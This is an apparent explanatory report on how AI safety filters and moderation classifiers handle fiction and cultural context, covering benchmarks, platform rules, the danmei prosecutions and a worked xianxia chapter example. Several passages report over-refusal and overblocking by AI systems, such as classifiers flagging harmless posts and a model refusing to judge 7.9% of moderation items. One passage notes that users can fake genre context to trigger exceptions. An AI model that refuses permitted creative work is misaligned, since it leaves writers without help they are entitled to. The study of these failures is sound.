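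How many harmful pictures a filter would miss as a result depends on its threshold. Both average scores would lead to a block at a threshold of 5, but only the regional judges' average would at 7. The researchers also told every judge, including the culture-blind one, which type of harm to look for. A real filter wouldn't get that hint, and the researchers think the gap would be larger without it.

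The gap appeared in all six regions, and Jang and colleagues found no overall split between East and West. On political scenes, the gap was 2.15 points for East Asia, 1.91 for North America and 0.97 for the Middle East. A model with no stated culture also missed American political codes, so it evidently does not just default to an American perspective.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from knowledge. The East Asian judge gave the East Asian scenes an average of 7.67 with its own region's notes, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with Europe's notes. The right notes therefore raised the average by only 0.22 points over no notes. The instruction to act as an expert on East Asia may explain much of the gap, perhaps by prompting the model to use knowledge from its training.

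With some other models, the persona also made the judge stricter about everything. GPT-5.5's scores rose by 0.58 points on the East Asian scenes and by 0.25 on the controls.

A regional perspective could lower scores too. Jang and colleagues had a judge without one score requests from an older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, and compared the results with those of three regional judges:

| Type of request | East Asia | South Asia | North America | No regional perspective |
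|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Government decisions | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Legal advice | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Health advice | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

This may not support the idea that culture-blind systems are too strict as well as too lenient. The North American judge lowered the score for health advice as much as the South Asian one did. If unfamiliarity with distant cultures were the cause, an American perspective should have made less difference. Perhaps a model acting as an anthropologist judges medical questions less strictly.

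The main test cannot measure how often a judge flags harmless pictures, because even the controls are harmful. A judge that knows a region's insults might start finding them in innocent pictures, and the test would not detect this. The requests are also all in English, leave out Africa and Oceania, and concern images that someone might ask for, not published art or fiction.

### What only one group finds unsafe

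Saakyan and colleagues, whose survey of safety datasets came up earlier, used ratings from people instead of AI personas. They used the World Values Survey, an international poll, to sort countries into four groups based on whether people's values are more traditional or more secular, and whether they prioritize economic and physical security or self-expression. Countries far apart on the map can therefore belong to the same group.

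The researchers then looked for items that exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. For each group, they used the votes to calculate H, the probability that most people in the group would call the item unsafe. They began by treating every possible level of disapproval as equally likely. The score for one group is then

S = H × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃) × …

where H₂, H₃ and so on are the probabilities for the other groups. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one group.

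In one such item, an angry commenter asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All 5 raters from traditional countries that value self-expression called the comment harmful, which gives H = 1 − (½)⁶ ≈ 0.98. None of the 8 raters from secular countries that value self-expression did, so H₂ = (½)⁹ ≈ 0.002. With just these two groups, S is about 0.98.

The share of culturally sensitive items could be calculated for six datasets. It was between 10.9% and 13.9% in five of them, although one of those five had only nine usable items, and 3% in the sixth. Saakyan and colleagues summarise this as roughly 10%.

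The figure depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers required S to be above 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%. Groups could have as few as three raters. If, for example, two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of three in another do, S is about 0.64, so the item counts at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. A single changed vote could put it below the lower threshold too.

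This measure is also about missed harm. It counts items that only one group finds unsafe, but not items that only one group finds safe. The second kind would be closer to the complaint of a web novelist whose readers see nothing wrong with a chapter that outsiders block. The datasets contain online comments, chatbot conversations and AI-generated pictures, so a separate study would have to look for such disagreements in novels.

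Considering the views of more cultures may also lead to more blocking. In three of the datasets, between 60% and 82% of the sensitive items were found unsafe only by raters from traditional, security-minded countries. Authors who hope that a filter with more cultural knowledge would block less of their work could be disappointed.

Saakyan and colleagues also asked four fairly small models to predict each group's judgements. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. This result is a reason to be wary of the AI anthropologists in *CuRSE-Bench*, although native speakers confirmed that its culture-specific scenes were harmful.

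### Meaning and permission

A Brazilian football fan can tell Meta what the monkey video means, and Meta can then remove it under its existing rule against comparing people to animals. The comment about the Church means much the same to everyone who reads it, but the raters disagree about whether it is acceptable, and more information about Catholicism wouldn't settle that. Calling it a missed harm, as the study does, means siding with one group of raters.

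Some of the political scenes in *CuRSE-Bench* may blur this distinction. The researchers' sources for East Asia include a lexicon of coded political terms and lists of words that trigger censorship on chat platforms. Someone from the region can confirm that a phrase mocks the government and could get its author into trouble, but whether the phrase is harmful depends on whether one agrees with the author or the censor. Mainland China supplies 71% of the East Asian requests, so part of the large political gap there could reflect what officials forbid. The number of requests that draw on those lists is unclear.

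Jang and colleagues say their labels do not mean that a whole community agrees, and they removed items whose meaning was disputed. That makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but it excludes the cases where members of a culture disagree, which are the hardest for a company that wants to follow "local standards".

### The danmei prosecutions

A graduate student in southern China wrote a 75-chapter novel in her spare time about a love affair between two men, with some sex scenes. She published it online and earned less than $400. In 2025, she came under criminal investigation in Gansu province, according to the Deccan Herald's *Chinese police detain dozens of writers over gay erotic online novels*, a reprint of a New York Times report. She told the police she hadn't known writing it could be a crime.

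She had published on Haitang Literature City, a Taiwanese site for adult fiction that readers in mainland China can reach only with software that bypasses state internet controls. Police in Anhui province began arresting Haitang's authors in June 2024. Caixin Global's *Police in Northwest China Detain Writers of Gay Erotic Fiction* (2025) records 12 cases in an Anhui court that November and December, which is consistent with the Times's count of at least 12 authors on trial. Yun Jian, one of the site's most popular writers, was sentenced to four and a half years and fined twice her earnings.

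Police in Lanzhou, Gansu, started a second round of questioning in April 2025. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many authors they pursued. Lawyers told the BBC that police had arrested at least 30 people since February, according to Xtra Magazine's *China is cracking down on gay fiction and erotica writers*. An anonymous source quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Chinese police crackdown on writers of online erotic fiction* (2025) thought the crackdown could involve 200 to 300 people.

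Chinese law bans works that "explicitly portray sexual behavior" but exempts those with scientific or artistic value. Officials have said that higher earnings or more clicks can make an offence more serious. State media have called the genre vulgar and said that it could distort young readers' sexual orientation.

Many of the genre's readers disagree, since they paid for the novels and some helped the authors pay their fines. Ziyulin's *When Writing Fiction Is Punished More Severely Than Rape* describes a reader who donated about 3,000 yuan (roughly $400) and lent one author ten times as much. But there were also conflicts among readers and authors. Some donors decided an author had deceived them and formed a group of about 200 to demand refunds. One of the first authors arrested had privately warned others, and when her messages leaked, critics accused her of profiteering from self-published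 books and getting everyone else into trouble.

The platform Haitang had its own interests. When an author asked it to delete her novels so that the police wouldn't find them, its editors first refused because paying readers would be furious. They agreed after she offered to give up tens of thousands of yuan in earnings. Some mainland platforms allow danmei only if nothing sexual happens "below the neck".

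An AI company that wanted to apply Chinese standards to danmei would therefore have to choose between the criminal law, the views of state media, the rules of mainland platforms and the tastes of readers. It couldn't assume that those readers speak for the country. The news reports quote lawyers, academics and fans who object to the prosecutions, but they cite no survey of the wider public. Even Ye Bin, a lawyer for four of the writers, accepts that protecting minors matters, but he argues that the obscenity standards, last updated in 2010, are out of date.

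Danmei also has readers outside China. Chik (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Global Danmei Fandom*, writes that it has become a fixture in American bookshops, and Bonet and Koch (2026), in *Romances gays, escritos por mujeres*, report that it now has its own imprint in Spain. If a reader in Madrid asks a chatbot to translate a Chinese novel from a Taiwanese website, it isn't obvious whether Spain, China or Taiwan counts as local.

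The prosecutions show that a country's official rules can be a poor guide to how a genre's readers understand it. But police and courts made these decisions, so they are not evidence that AI filters misjudge danmei.

### One rule everywhere

Authors like the graduate student are a good reason to have universal rules. If a company lets each government decide what is offensive, dissidents and minorities may lose the company's protection where they need it most. A single rule also gives equal treatment to two people who post the same picture, and the company doesn't have to decide where a novel belongs.

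But a single rule may reflect the customs of whoever writes it. Meta's global ban on showing women's nipples, for example, makes an ordinary photograph of a Himba woman a violation. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) argues that models trained mostly on Western material favour Western languages, art and forms of knowledge. It cites Alexandra Xanthaki, a UN expert on cultural rights, who said that such "tools are not neutral".

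Defenders of universal rules can reply that a company may apply one principle with local knowledge, as the Board wanted Meta to do with the emojis. This approach addresses misunderstandings, but not cases where everyone understands a rule and it still conflicts with a harmless custom.

### A rule for each place

Germany generally bans the public display of Nazi symbols, while the United States protects it as free speech. Both countries have historical reasons for their laws, and German voters could reasonably ask why a company in California should overrule them. They can vote out a government over its speech laws, but not a company's policy team. People who live in a place also bear most of the consequences when abuse there goes unnoticed.

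Companies usually learn what a country wants from its government, and not every government answers to voters. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a model for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. An Emirati satirist might welcome a chatbot that uses the dialect but still object to its politics.

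In its stated policy, OpenAI tries to separate the two. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that in products like ChatGPT, localization should not override any rule above the lowest level unless the law requires it. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that localization may change a model's language or tone but not the substance of the facts. If ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, it should tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

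The exception for legal compliance could matter a lot for fiction. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell a user who asks about gay rights that the request breaks the law. A user who asked for a chaste danmei scene might get the same message, but would at least know that the law had blocked the story and not a classifier that mistook it for pornography. OpenAI's promise of a notice applies to products it offers directly to consumers, so it may not cover a version built for a government. OpenAI's ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance applies everywhere.

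### The human-rights position

Karima Bennoune, who held the UN's cultural-rights post before Xanthaki, rejected the idea that we must choose between universal rights and cultural diversity. Her 2018 report, *Universality, cultural diversity and cultural rights*, calls for defending both cultural rights and universal rights against people who use culture as a weapon. She told a UN committee that appeals to culture do not release states from their human rights obligations, according to the United Nations' *Relativist Claims on Culture Do Not Absolve States from Human Rights Obligations*. A culture belongs to its dissenters and minorities as well as its officials, so a government that silences dissenters or minorities can't claim to be protecting their culture.

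Under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, a government may restrict speech only through a clear law, for a recognised purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and only as far as necessary. The Board applies much the same test to Meta, and in the emoji cases it found that removing both posts was necessary and proportionate.

The danmei prosecutions do badly on this test. The law is vague, and prison is a severe punishment for fiction that adults chose to read. An age limit could protect minors and would be a much milder restriction. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

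The test also applies to the angry comment on the Church. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has said that laws against disrespect for a religion generally violate the treaty, unless they target speech that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. On this view, even if the raters who found the comment harmful were sincerely offended, their offence isn't enough to justify a ban.

Sceptics can point out that the test often shifts the argument about local standards without settling it, because the treaty lists public morals among the purposes that can justify a restriction, and morals vary from place to place. In 1994, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film that mocked Christian beliefs, partly because it thought the authorities in mostly Catholic Tyrol were better placed than an international court to judge what was needed there. Three of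 the nine judges disagreed. The UN committee has since said that restrictions based on morals must not rest on a single tradition. This narrows the exception, but someone still has to decide which restrictions it allows.

The treaty also binds governments, whereas a company that declines to write a sex scene is not imprisoning anyone. It may have ordinary commercial reasons, and the writer can try another service. The argument for holding companies to a similar test is stronger when most translators and writing tools depend on models from a few of them. Under such a test, a company could easily justify refusing to sexualise children, but it would struggle to justify refusing a chaste love scene between two men on the grounds that a government finds the genre vulgar.

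## How can rules and classifiers take genre and culture into account?

Most rules for chatbots and publishing platforms already make some allowance for fiction, but few specify exactly when it applies. Even a clear rule helps only if the system enforcing it can follow it. Researchers have recently tested that ability with pictures, chatbot conversations and social media posts, but apparently not with novels.

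### What current rules say about fiction

OpenAI's Model Spec is among the most detailed sets of rules for AI models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the February 2025 version as a five-level chain of command in which higher levels override lower ones. The spec prohibits sexual content involving minors, including fictional ones. It classes erotica and extreme gore as sensitive, so a model may write them only in appropriate contexts, such as creative or historical ones. Under a separate rule, a model may translate or otherwise transform text that the user supplies, even if it contains sensitive material, as long as nothing in it is prohibited and the model adds nothing worse.

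The October 2025 version also lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. That could justify refusing a harmless scene because it would embarrass the company, which makes refusals harder for a writer to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec is partly a target, not a description of how current models behave. A novelist may therefore have read the spec correctly even if a model refuses a scene that the spec seems to allow.

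Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists refusing to engage with fiction as a sign of excessive caution, but asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using a story to extract dangerous information. A few limits hold in every context, including a ban on child sexual abuse material. The constitution also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but a danmei translator could not use that instruction to predict which scenes Claude will translate.

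Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, allows the company to make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations" but gives no criteria for them. YouTube uses the same four terms and explains them in more detail. In December 2025, it expanded the explanation in its rules on nudity, child safety, self-harm, dangerous content, hate speech and misinformation, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025). The new examples Naidu lists are political, such as parliamentary debates and campaign speeches, and none concerns ritual or custom.

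YouTube also warns uploaders that for some material the context must appear in the video itself, because a title or description may not be enough. A documentary maker can meet that requirement with a sentence of narration, but a web novelist would find a similar rule harder to follow, since the explanation for a strange scene in chapter 31 may be in chapter 4.

The story platform Wattpad changed its rules in August 2026. Its ban on stories "created primarily for sexual arousal" leaves room for adult themes that serve the plot, according to a post by Keisha D. Writers began moving years of work to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, almost immediately. Keisha D predicts that those who stay will cut intimate scenes to get past the filter, and that stories about queer characters will be flagged first. The post appeared only weeks after the change and includes no count of removals.

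YouTube's exception depends on what surrounds the restricted material, while Wattpad's ban depends on why the author wrote it. An author's purpose is much harder to check, especially for a system that reads one chapter at a time. If the lovers in a slow romance first sleep together in chapter 60, that chapter may seem to have been written only to arouse readers.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

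A conventional safety classifier learns one policy during training, so a platform that changes its rules has to retrain it. Some newer classifiers instead receive the written policy along with each item. With one of these, a web-novel site could add a line allowing fictional duels and apply it to the next upload.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such systems follow a change of policy. They combined 265 pictures with 28 policies to make 2,000 cases. Nearly every picture violates some policies and complies with others, so a system can't succeed just by recognising pictures that look dangerous. Alongside F1, the researchers report a policy shift score, based on pairs of cases with the same picture but opposite correct answers. A pair counts only if the system gets both cases right.

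| System | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The second column of scores is more useful for writers. Half of the cases break the policy, so a program that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67 but a policy shift score of zero. GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning, has a respectable F1 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes, so a platform that gave it a lenient rule on fiction would probably see little benefit.

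PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own classifier, learned from similar pairs. During training, it received the same picture under a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. If s is the score for "unsafe", the training penalty for the pair is

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

The penalty disappears once the first score exceeds the second by a margin m. If a classifier relies only on the picture, the two scores are equal and the full penalty applies. Without the penalty, the classifier's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even with the same extra training examples.

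However, PolicyShiftGuard gave the right verdict only 69.9% of the time on policies absent from its training, compared with 78.3% for Gemini. It still handled more of the opposite pairs correctly than Gemini did, and took about a sixth of a second per picture, compared with Gemini's six seconds. A platform with an unusual policy might get better verdicts from the slower general model.

One of those unfamiliar policies, "Fiction Only", is for game stores and creative platforms. It allows fictional gore and weapons of every kind but blocks real gore. It also blocks self-harm and extremist symbols unless they have a fictional framing. Song and colleagues turned each policy into a formula that determines the correct answer from a list of facts about the picture. In the "Fiction Only" formula, a picture counts as having a fictional framing if it contains fictional graphic violence.

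A web novel's cover might show its hero on a ledge, about to fall into another world. The formula blocks this picture as self-harm if it has no blood, but allows it if the artist adds a monster's severed head. It also allows footage of a real killing with a gory game screenshot on top. No platform is known to use this formula, and the main results don't show how well any system followed it. But it shows how a sensible sentence can become a bad rule when someone reduces it to a checklist.

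### Why exceptions are difficult

Most allowances for fiction are exceptions to a general ban, so a classifier must decide whether the ban applies and whether the exception lifts it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions for a total of about 29, and the third had about 33 rules written in the vocabulary of an invented framework. The system had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

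GPT-5.5 did this perfectly for 54.0% of the first policies, 35.3% of the second and 12.9% of the third. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. The task is also stricter than an ordinary yes-or-no verdict, because one mistake about one rule spoils the whole answer. If mistakes are independent, the accuracy per rule is roughly

0.540^(1/16) ≈ 96%, 0.353^(1/29) ≈ 96%, 0.129^(1/33) ≈ 94%

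By this rough estimate, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate per rule with exceptions as without them, and much of the first drop comes from having more rules to get wrong. A short policy may therefore be safer than a thorough one, since a platform that adds a separate exception for every genre could make more mistakes overall.

For most models, the exceptions were still the largest source of errors on the second kind of policy. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. On the first policies, models sometimes mistook a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied for its own view. The same weakness could matter for novels, which are full of statements the author attributes to somebody else, although the test contained no novels.

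Asking about one rule at a time, alongside the relevant exceptions, raised GPT-5.5's share of perfect answers on the second policies from 35.3% to 51.5%. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open classifier that reads policies, the share rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 showed no such gain on the policies with invented vocabulary. Asking about each rule separately takes many more calls to the model, but a platform could reserve this method for chapters it would otherwise block.

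The scores exclude cases where the model refused to answer, as GPT-5.5 did 7.9% of the time, so a system meant to catch a filter's mistakes can apparently add its own by refusing to read the material.

### Instructions or past decisions?

A platform can explain its policy to a model in words or show it examples of earlier decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two methods on posts from Bluesky, a social network. People judged that 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts broke the rules. On this sample, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with full written instructions and 0.59 with typical examples of each violation, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system.

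An author worried about misfires would also compare how often the systems flag harmless posts. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none in this sample, though it caught only 12% of the violations. With the written instructions, Gemini caught 67%, but just over half of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 15 of the harmless posts (1.5%). These estimates are based on only about 27 violations, and the posts are much shorter than chapters.

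When the researchers gave models only short definitions of each violation, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. This is encouraging for genre rules, since a definition of gore that doesn't mention fictional duels gives the model no instructions for handling them.

Examples worked less well when they closely resembled the post under review. For each type of violation, the researchers picked the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had already acted on, and the models then flagged too much. This may have happened because the ten safe examples weren't chosen for similarity. A system shown ten blocked sword fights and ten harmless news posts could easily flag every sword fight. Adding harmless sword fights to the examples might correct this, but the study didn't test it. Using examples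 also roughly tripled the cost of running the commercial models and made one open model more than six times slower.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested classifiers built for safety. Llama Guard 4, using its own categories, flagged 15.3% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, though people judged none of them unsafe. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5%, still more than double the 2.0% flagged by the general model it was built from. Shieldstral, a newer classifier designed to accept different policies, flagged 7.3%. So a model that accepts a written policy may still overblock.

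Even good instructions leave room for disagreement. When two open models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and their agreement with each other was only fair. An author who appeals a decision may get a different answer from a different reviewer under the same rule.

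### Local data and readers who know the genre

Some errors come from gaps in the training data, which a better policy may not fix. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classifier that the Singapore government uses. People there mix English with Chinese, Malay and other languages in a variety called Singlish. The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean forum comments and 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets. Adding the English datasets to the forum comments raised the score only to 81.5%.

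The system is small, with 26,207 training texts, and takes about a minute to retrain on an ordinary processor. Retraining is fast because an existing OpenAI model turns each text into a numerical summary, and only a small classifier has to be trained on those summaries. A web-novel publisher could afford something similar, but it would need labelled chapters from its own genres and would still depend on the company that supplies the underlying model.

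The results also show that a local classifier can work well for one of a country's languages and less well for another. On one test, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% for Singlish, against 64.0% for OpenAI's moderation service. For Tamil, an official language of Singapore, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6%, below Google's 73.4%. Adding Tamil and Malay translations made by a language model to the training data lowered performance, perhaps because the translations lost the abuse or its context. A xianxia classifier should likewise probably learn from real chapters, since machine-written imitations may leave out what makes the genre hard to judge.

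F1 scores don't show how much LionGuard 2 reduced misfires, and much of its advantage may come from recognising local insults. The texts are comments and chatbot queries, and a fluent Singlish writer may know nothing about fantasy novels.

Tan and colleagues used local people in two ways that would also work for a genre. They compared six language models with six human annotators and used the three models that agreed best with the people to label the training data. Later, native speakers wrote 391 difficult cases to find the finished classifier's weak points, including its trouble with Tamil. A publisher could ask regular danmei readers to do both jobs, but it would also need to recruit people who might object to the genre, because the ratings from different regions showed that understanding a text doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

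Outsiders can test the large companies' models too. OpenAI put its February 2025 Model Spec in the public domain and released prompts for checking models against it. Readers of xianxia could use the same format to write harmless test scenes for matched comparisons.

### Who should supply the context?

A classifier can use information about genre only if someone provides it. The obvious candidate is the operator, the business that builds a service on a company's model. A translation site knows that a file is chapter 31 of a fantasy serial, and could attach a short note:

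> This is a chapter from a Chinese fantasy novel for adults and older teenagers. "Pills" are magical medicines. "Senior brother" is a rank in a school, not a family relationship. "Courting death" is a taunt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both give an operator's instructions more weight than a user's, within limits that neither operators nor users can change. This makes sense because an operator usually has an account, a contract and a business to lose. The user of a general chatbot may have none of these, but can still explain a scene, and a model can consider the explanation without treating it as proof.

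Nobody appears to have measured how much a genre note reduces misfires. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which annotators called fewer tweets offensive once they knew the dialect. In SafePyramid, models did worst with rules written in an invented vocabulary, which is some reason to keep the note short. The comparison is loose, since xianxia's unfamiliar words are in the story rather than the rules, and large models have probably been trained on some of the genre. The note should also describe the work rather than its author, since details about the user changed refusal rates in the earlier tests of GPT-3.5.

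### Warnings, age limits and appeals

When a classifier is unsure about a chapter, a platform has options other than blocking it. Wattpad's *Transparency Report* says that when someone reports a story, a reviewer decides whether to leave it visible, mark it as mature or remove it. A mistaken mature label does less harm than a mistaken removal because the author still has readers.

Suppose a filter loses 20 points for publishing a chapter that needed a violence warning without one, and 10 points for blocking a harmless chapter. Let p be the probability that a chapter needs the warning. If the filter can only block a chapter or publish it unmarked, the blocking threshold for p from the earlier formula is 10 / (10 + 20), or about 33%.

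Suppose a label prevents most of the harm, so that labelling a chapter that is too violent loses 4 points and labelling a harmless one loses 1. Labelling is then better than publishing unmarked when 20p > 4p + (1 − p), or p above about 6%. Blocking is better than labelling only when 4p + (1 − p) > 10(1 − p), or p above about 69%. With labels available, readers can still get chapters with p between 33% and 69%, which would otherwise be blocked.

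But chapters between 6% and 33%, most of which are harmless, now carry a warning. A platform that replaces blocks with labels should therefore count wrong labels as well as wrong blocks. If it labels danmei more readily than comparable romances about men and women, the bias remains in a milder form.

Age limits work in a similar way. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, but should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. A 15-year-old could reasonably get help writing a duel but not an explicit love scene. This depends on knowing the user's age, and a system that mistakes adults for teenagers would wrongly apply the teenage limits to everything they write.

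Appeals can correct errors, but the review itself can harm an author. In an older notice, Wattpad said that authors could appeal against a removal, and that a story under investigation would not appear in searches or rankings until the review ended. Serial authors gain many of their readers through rankings, so a harmless story could lose part of its audience even if the reviewer clears it. Keeping the story visible during review would be fairer when the concern is a duel, but when the concern is the sexualisation of a child, it is better to hide a harmless story by mistake than to leave a harmful one visible.

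### Deciding one chapter

In chapter 31, Wen Lan, the xianxia disciple from earlier, meets a 900-year-old river spirit who appears as a small girl when she begs villagers for dumplings and as a grey-haired woman when she fights. The Blood Demon arrives and tells them they are courting death. Wen Lan cuts off his sword arm, but he swallows a pill and the arm grows back.

A translator submits the chapter to a site for readers aged 13 and over. The site allows fictional violence but labels prolonged gore as mature. It forbids sexual content involving minors and usable instructions for serious harm. A classifier flags the chapter for violence, and the system then works through five questions.

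**What does the chapter depict?** It contains a sword fight, a severed arm, blood, a pill and a child who turns into an old woman, but no sex, nudity or self-harm. Recording these facts before reaching a verdict makes a later dispute easier to settle, because an author can point to any that were recorded wrongly. Facts may also be easier to agree on than verdicts. The three models that listed facts for PolicyShiftGuard all agreed 97.5% of the time, although many of those facts were presumably obvious absences, such as no cannabis in a picture of a swimmer.

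Rules and classifiers need to account for what a genre's terms mean. In cultivation web novels, for example, "courting death" is a taunt and a pill can be magical medicine. A 900-year-old character may be disguised as a girl, but, as with drawn characters, her stated age doesn't make her an adult under child-safety rules.

**What would the text enable outside the story?** A reader learns nothing useful about injuring people or making drugs, since the pill has no real ingredients and nobody can regrow an arm.

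**Does a firm prohibition apply?** The scenes with the girl are about dumplings, so the rule on sexual content involving minors doesn't apply. If the narrator described her body in sexual terms, the system should block the chapter at this step, and neither the 900 years nor the genre should change that.

The site should choose the least restrictive response and publish the full translation. The chapter doesn't need the mature label either, because one severed arm is probably not prolonged gore.

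Small changes would lead to different answers:

| Change to the chapter | Question that decides it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The duel includes four pages of close description of wounds | Least restrictive response | Publish with the mature label |
| The pill's recipe works as a real poison | Use outside the story | Omit the recipe, mark the gap and publish the rest |
| The narrator sexualises the girl | Firm prohibition | Block |
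| The site serves children under ten | Least restrictive response | Keep the chapter off that site |
| The system receives only the page with the pill | Meaning of the terms | Fetch the earlier pages or ask a reviewer |

A company might prefer to check the firm prohibitions first, because no answer to other questions can override them. That would work if the system still had the facts of the story and the meanings of its terms during the check. The company may add a genre note explaining that "boys' love" is the name of a genre and that the lovers are adults, but no note should be able to switch off the prohibition.

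### Faked context, stereotypes and cost

Anyone can type "this is a xianxia novel" above a request. SafePyramid suggests that such a false label could work, since models sometimes applied an exception because of a single phrase. But as with false claims to be translating, a user gains little by lying if the policy already allows the material, and a recipe for a real poison fails the third question in any genre.

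A lie about context can achieve more when material is acceptable only because of its context. For example, a policy may allow extreme gore only in serious creative work. In such cases, an operator's note deserves more weight than a user's, and a system can check whether the request looks like part of a story with characters, events and earlier chapters. A determined liar can supply those story details too, but for gore, the result is that the liar reads a gory passage, which a company may decide to accept.

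Exceptions can also easily reduce a culture to a stereotype, as the test policies in *PolicyShiftGuard* show. An "India Friendly" policy blocks every picture of beef, although many Indians eat it, including Muslims, Christians and some Hindus. A policy for halal and kosher communities blocks alcohol, so it would block the wine that many Jewish families drink on the Sabbath. The "Western" policy lists "Individual Freedom of Expression" as a principle and blocks only rude gestures. Song and colleagues wrote these policies to test whether models follow instructions, not to describe real communities, but a company in a hurry could write similar ones.

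Banning everything that any culture considers taboo doesn't solve the problem. Another policy, meant for global brands, aims at "Maximum Neutrality" by blocking pork, beef, alcohol, rude gestures, breaches of etiquette and tattoos of any style. It would block a portrait of a Māori elder with a traditional facial tattoo. A better rule would describe particular practices and works rather than assign a level of permissiveness to a whole people. For example, it could include a public exception for Indigenous ceremonies. People from the community would also need to revise the rule regularly, and they may not agree with one another.

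The cost of specialists is the most practical objection. Suppose a site receives 20,000 chapters a day, its classifier flags 1,000, and asking about one rule at a time clears all but 200. If a specialist needs ten minutes per chapter, the site must pay for about 33 hours of reading a day, or four to five full-time staff. A large platform can afford that, but a small translation site probably can't.

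Reviewing books instead of chapters would cut the work. Errors tend to repeat within a novel, so a specialist who finds that the Blood Demon's name is harmless could apply that finding to every later chapter. If the 200 chapters come from 40 books, the site may need only 40 careful decisions, plus quick checks of the rest. The finding should cover only the name, because if it cleared the whole book, an author could publish thirty innocent chapters and then a forbidden one. A specialist's mistake would spread, as Meta's did when it added the Colombian police cartoon to its image bank, so the site should reopen the finding when readers complain or an appeal succeeds.
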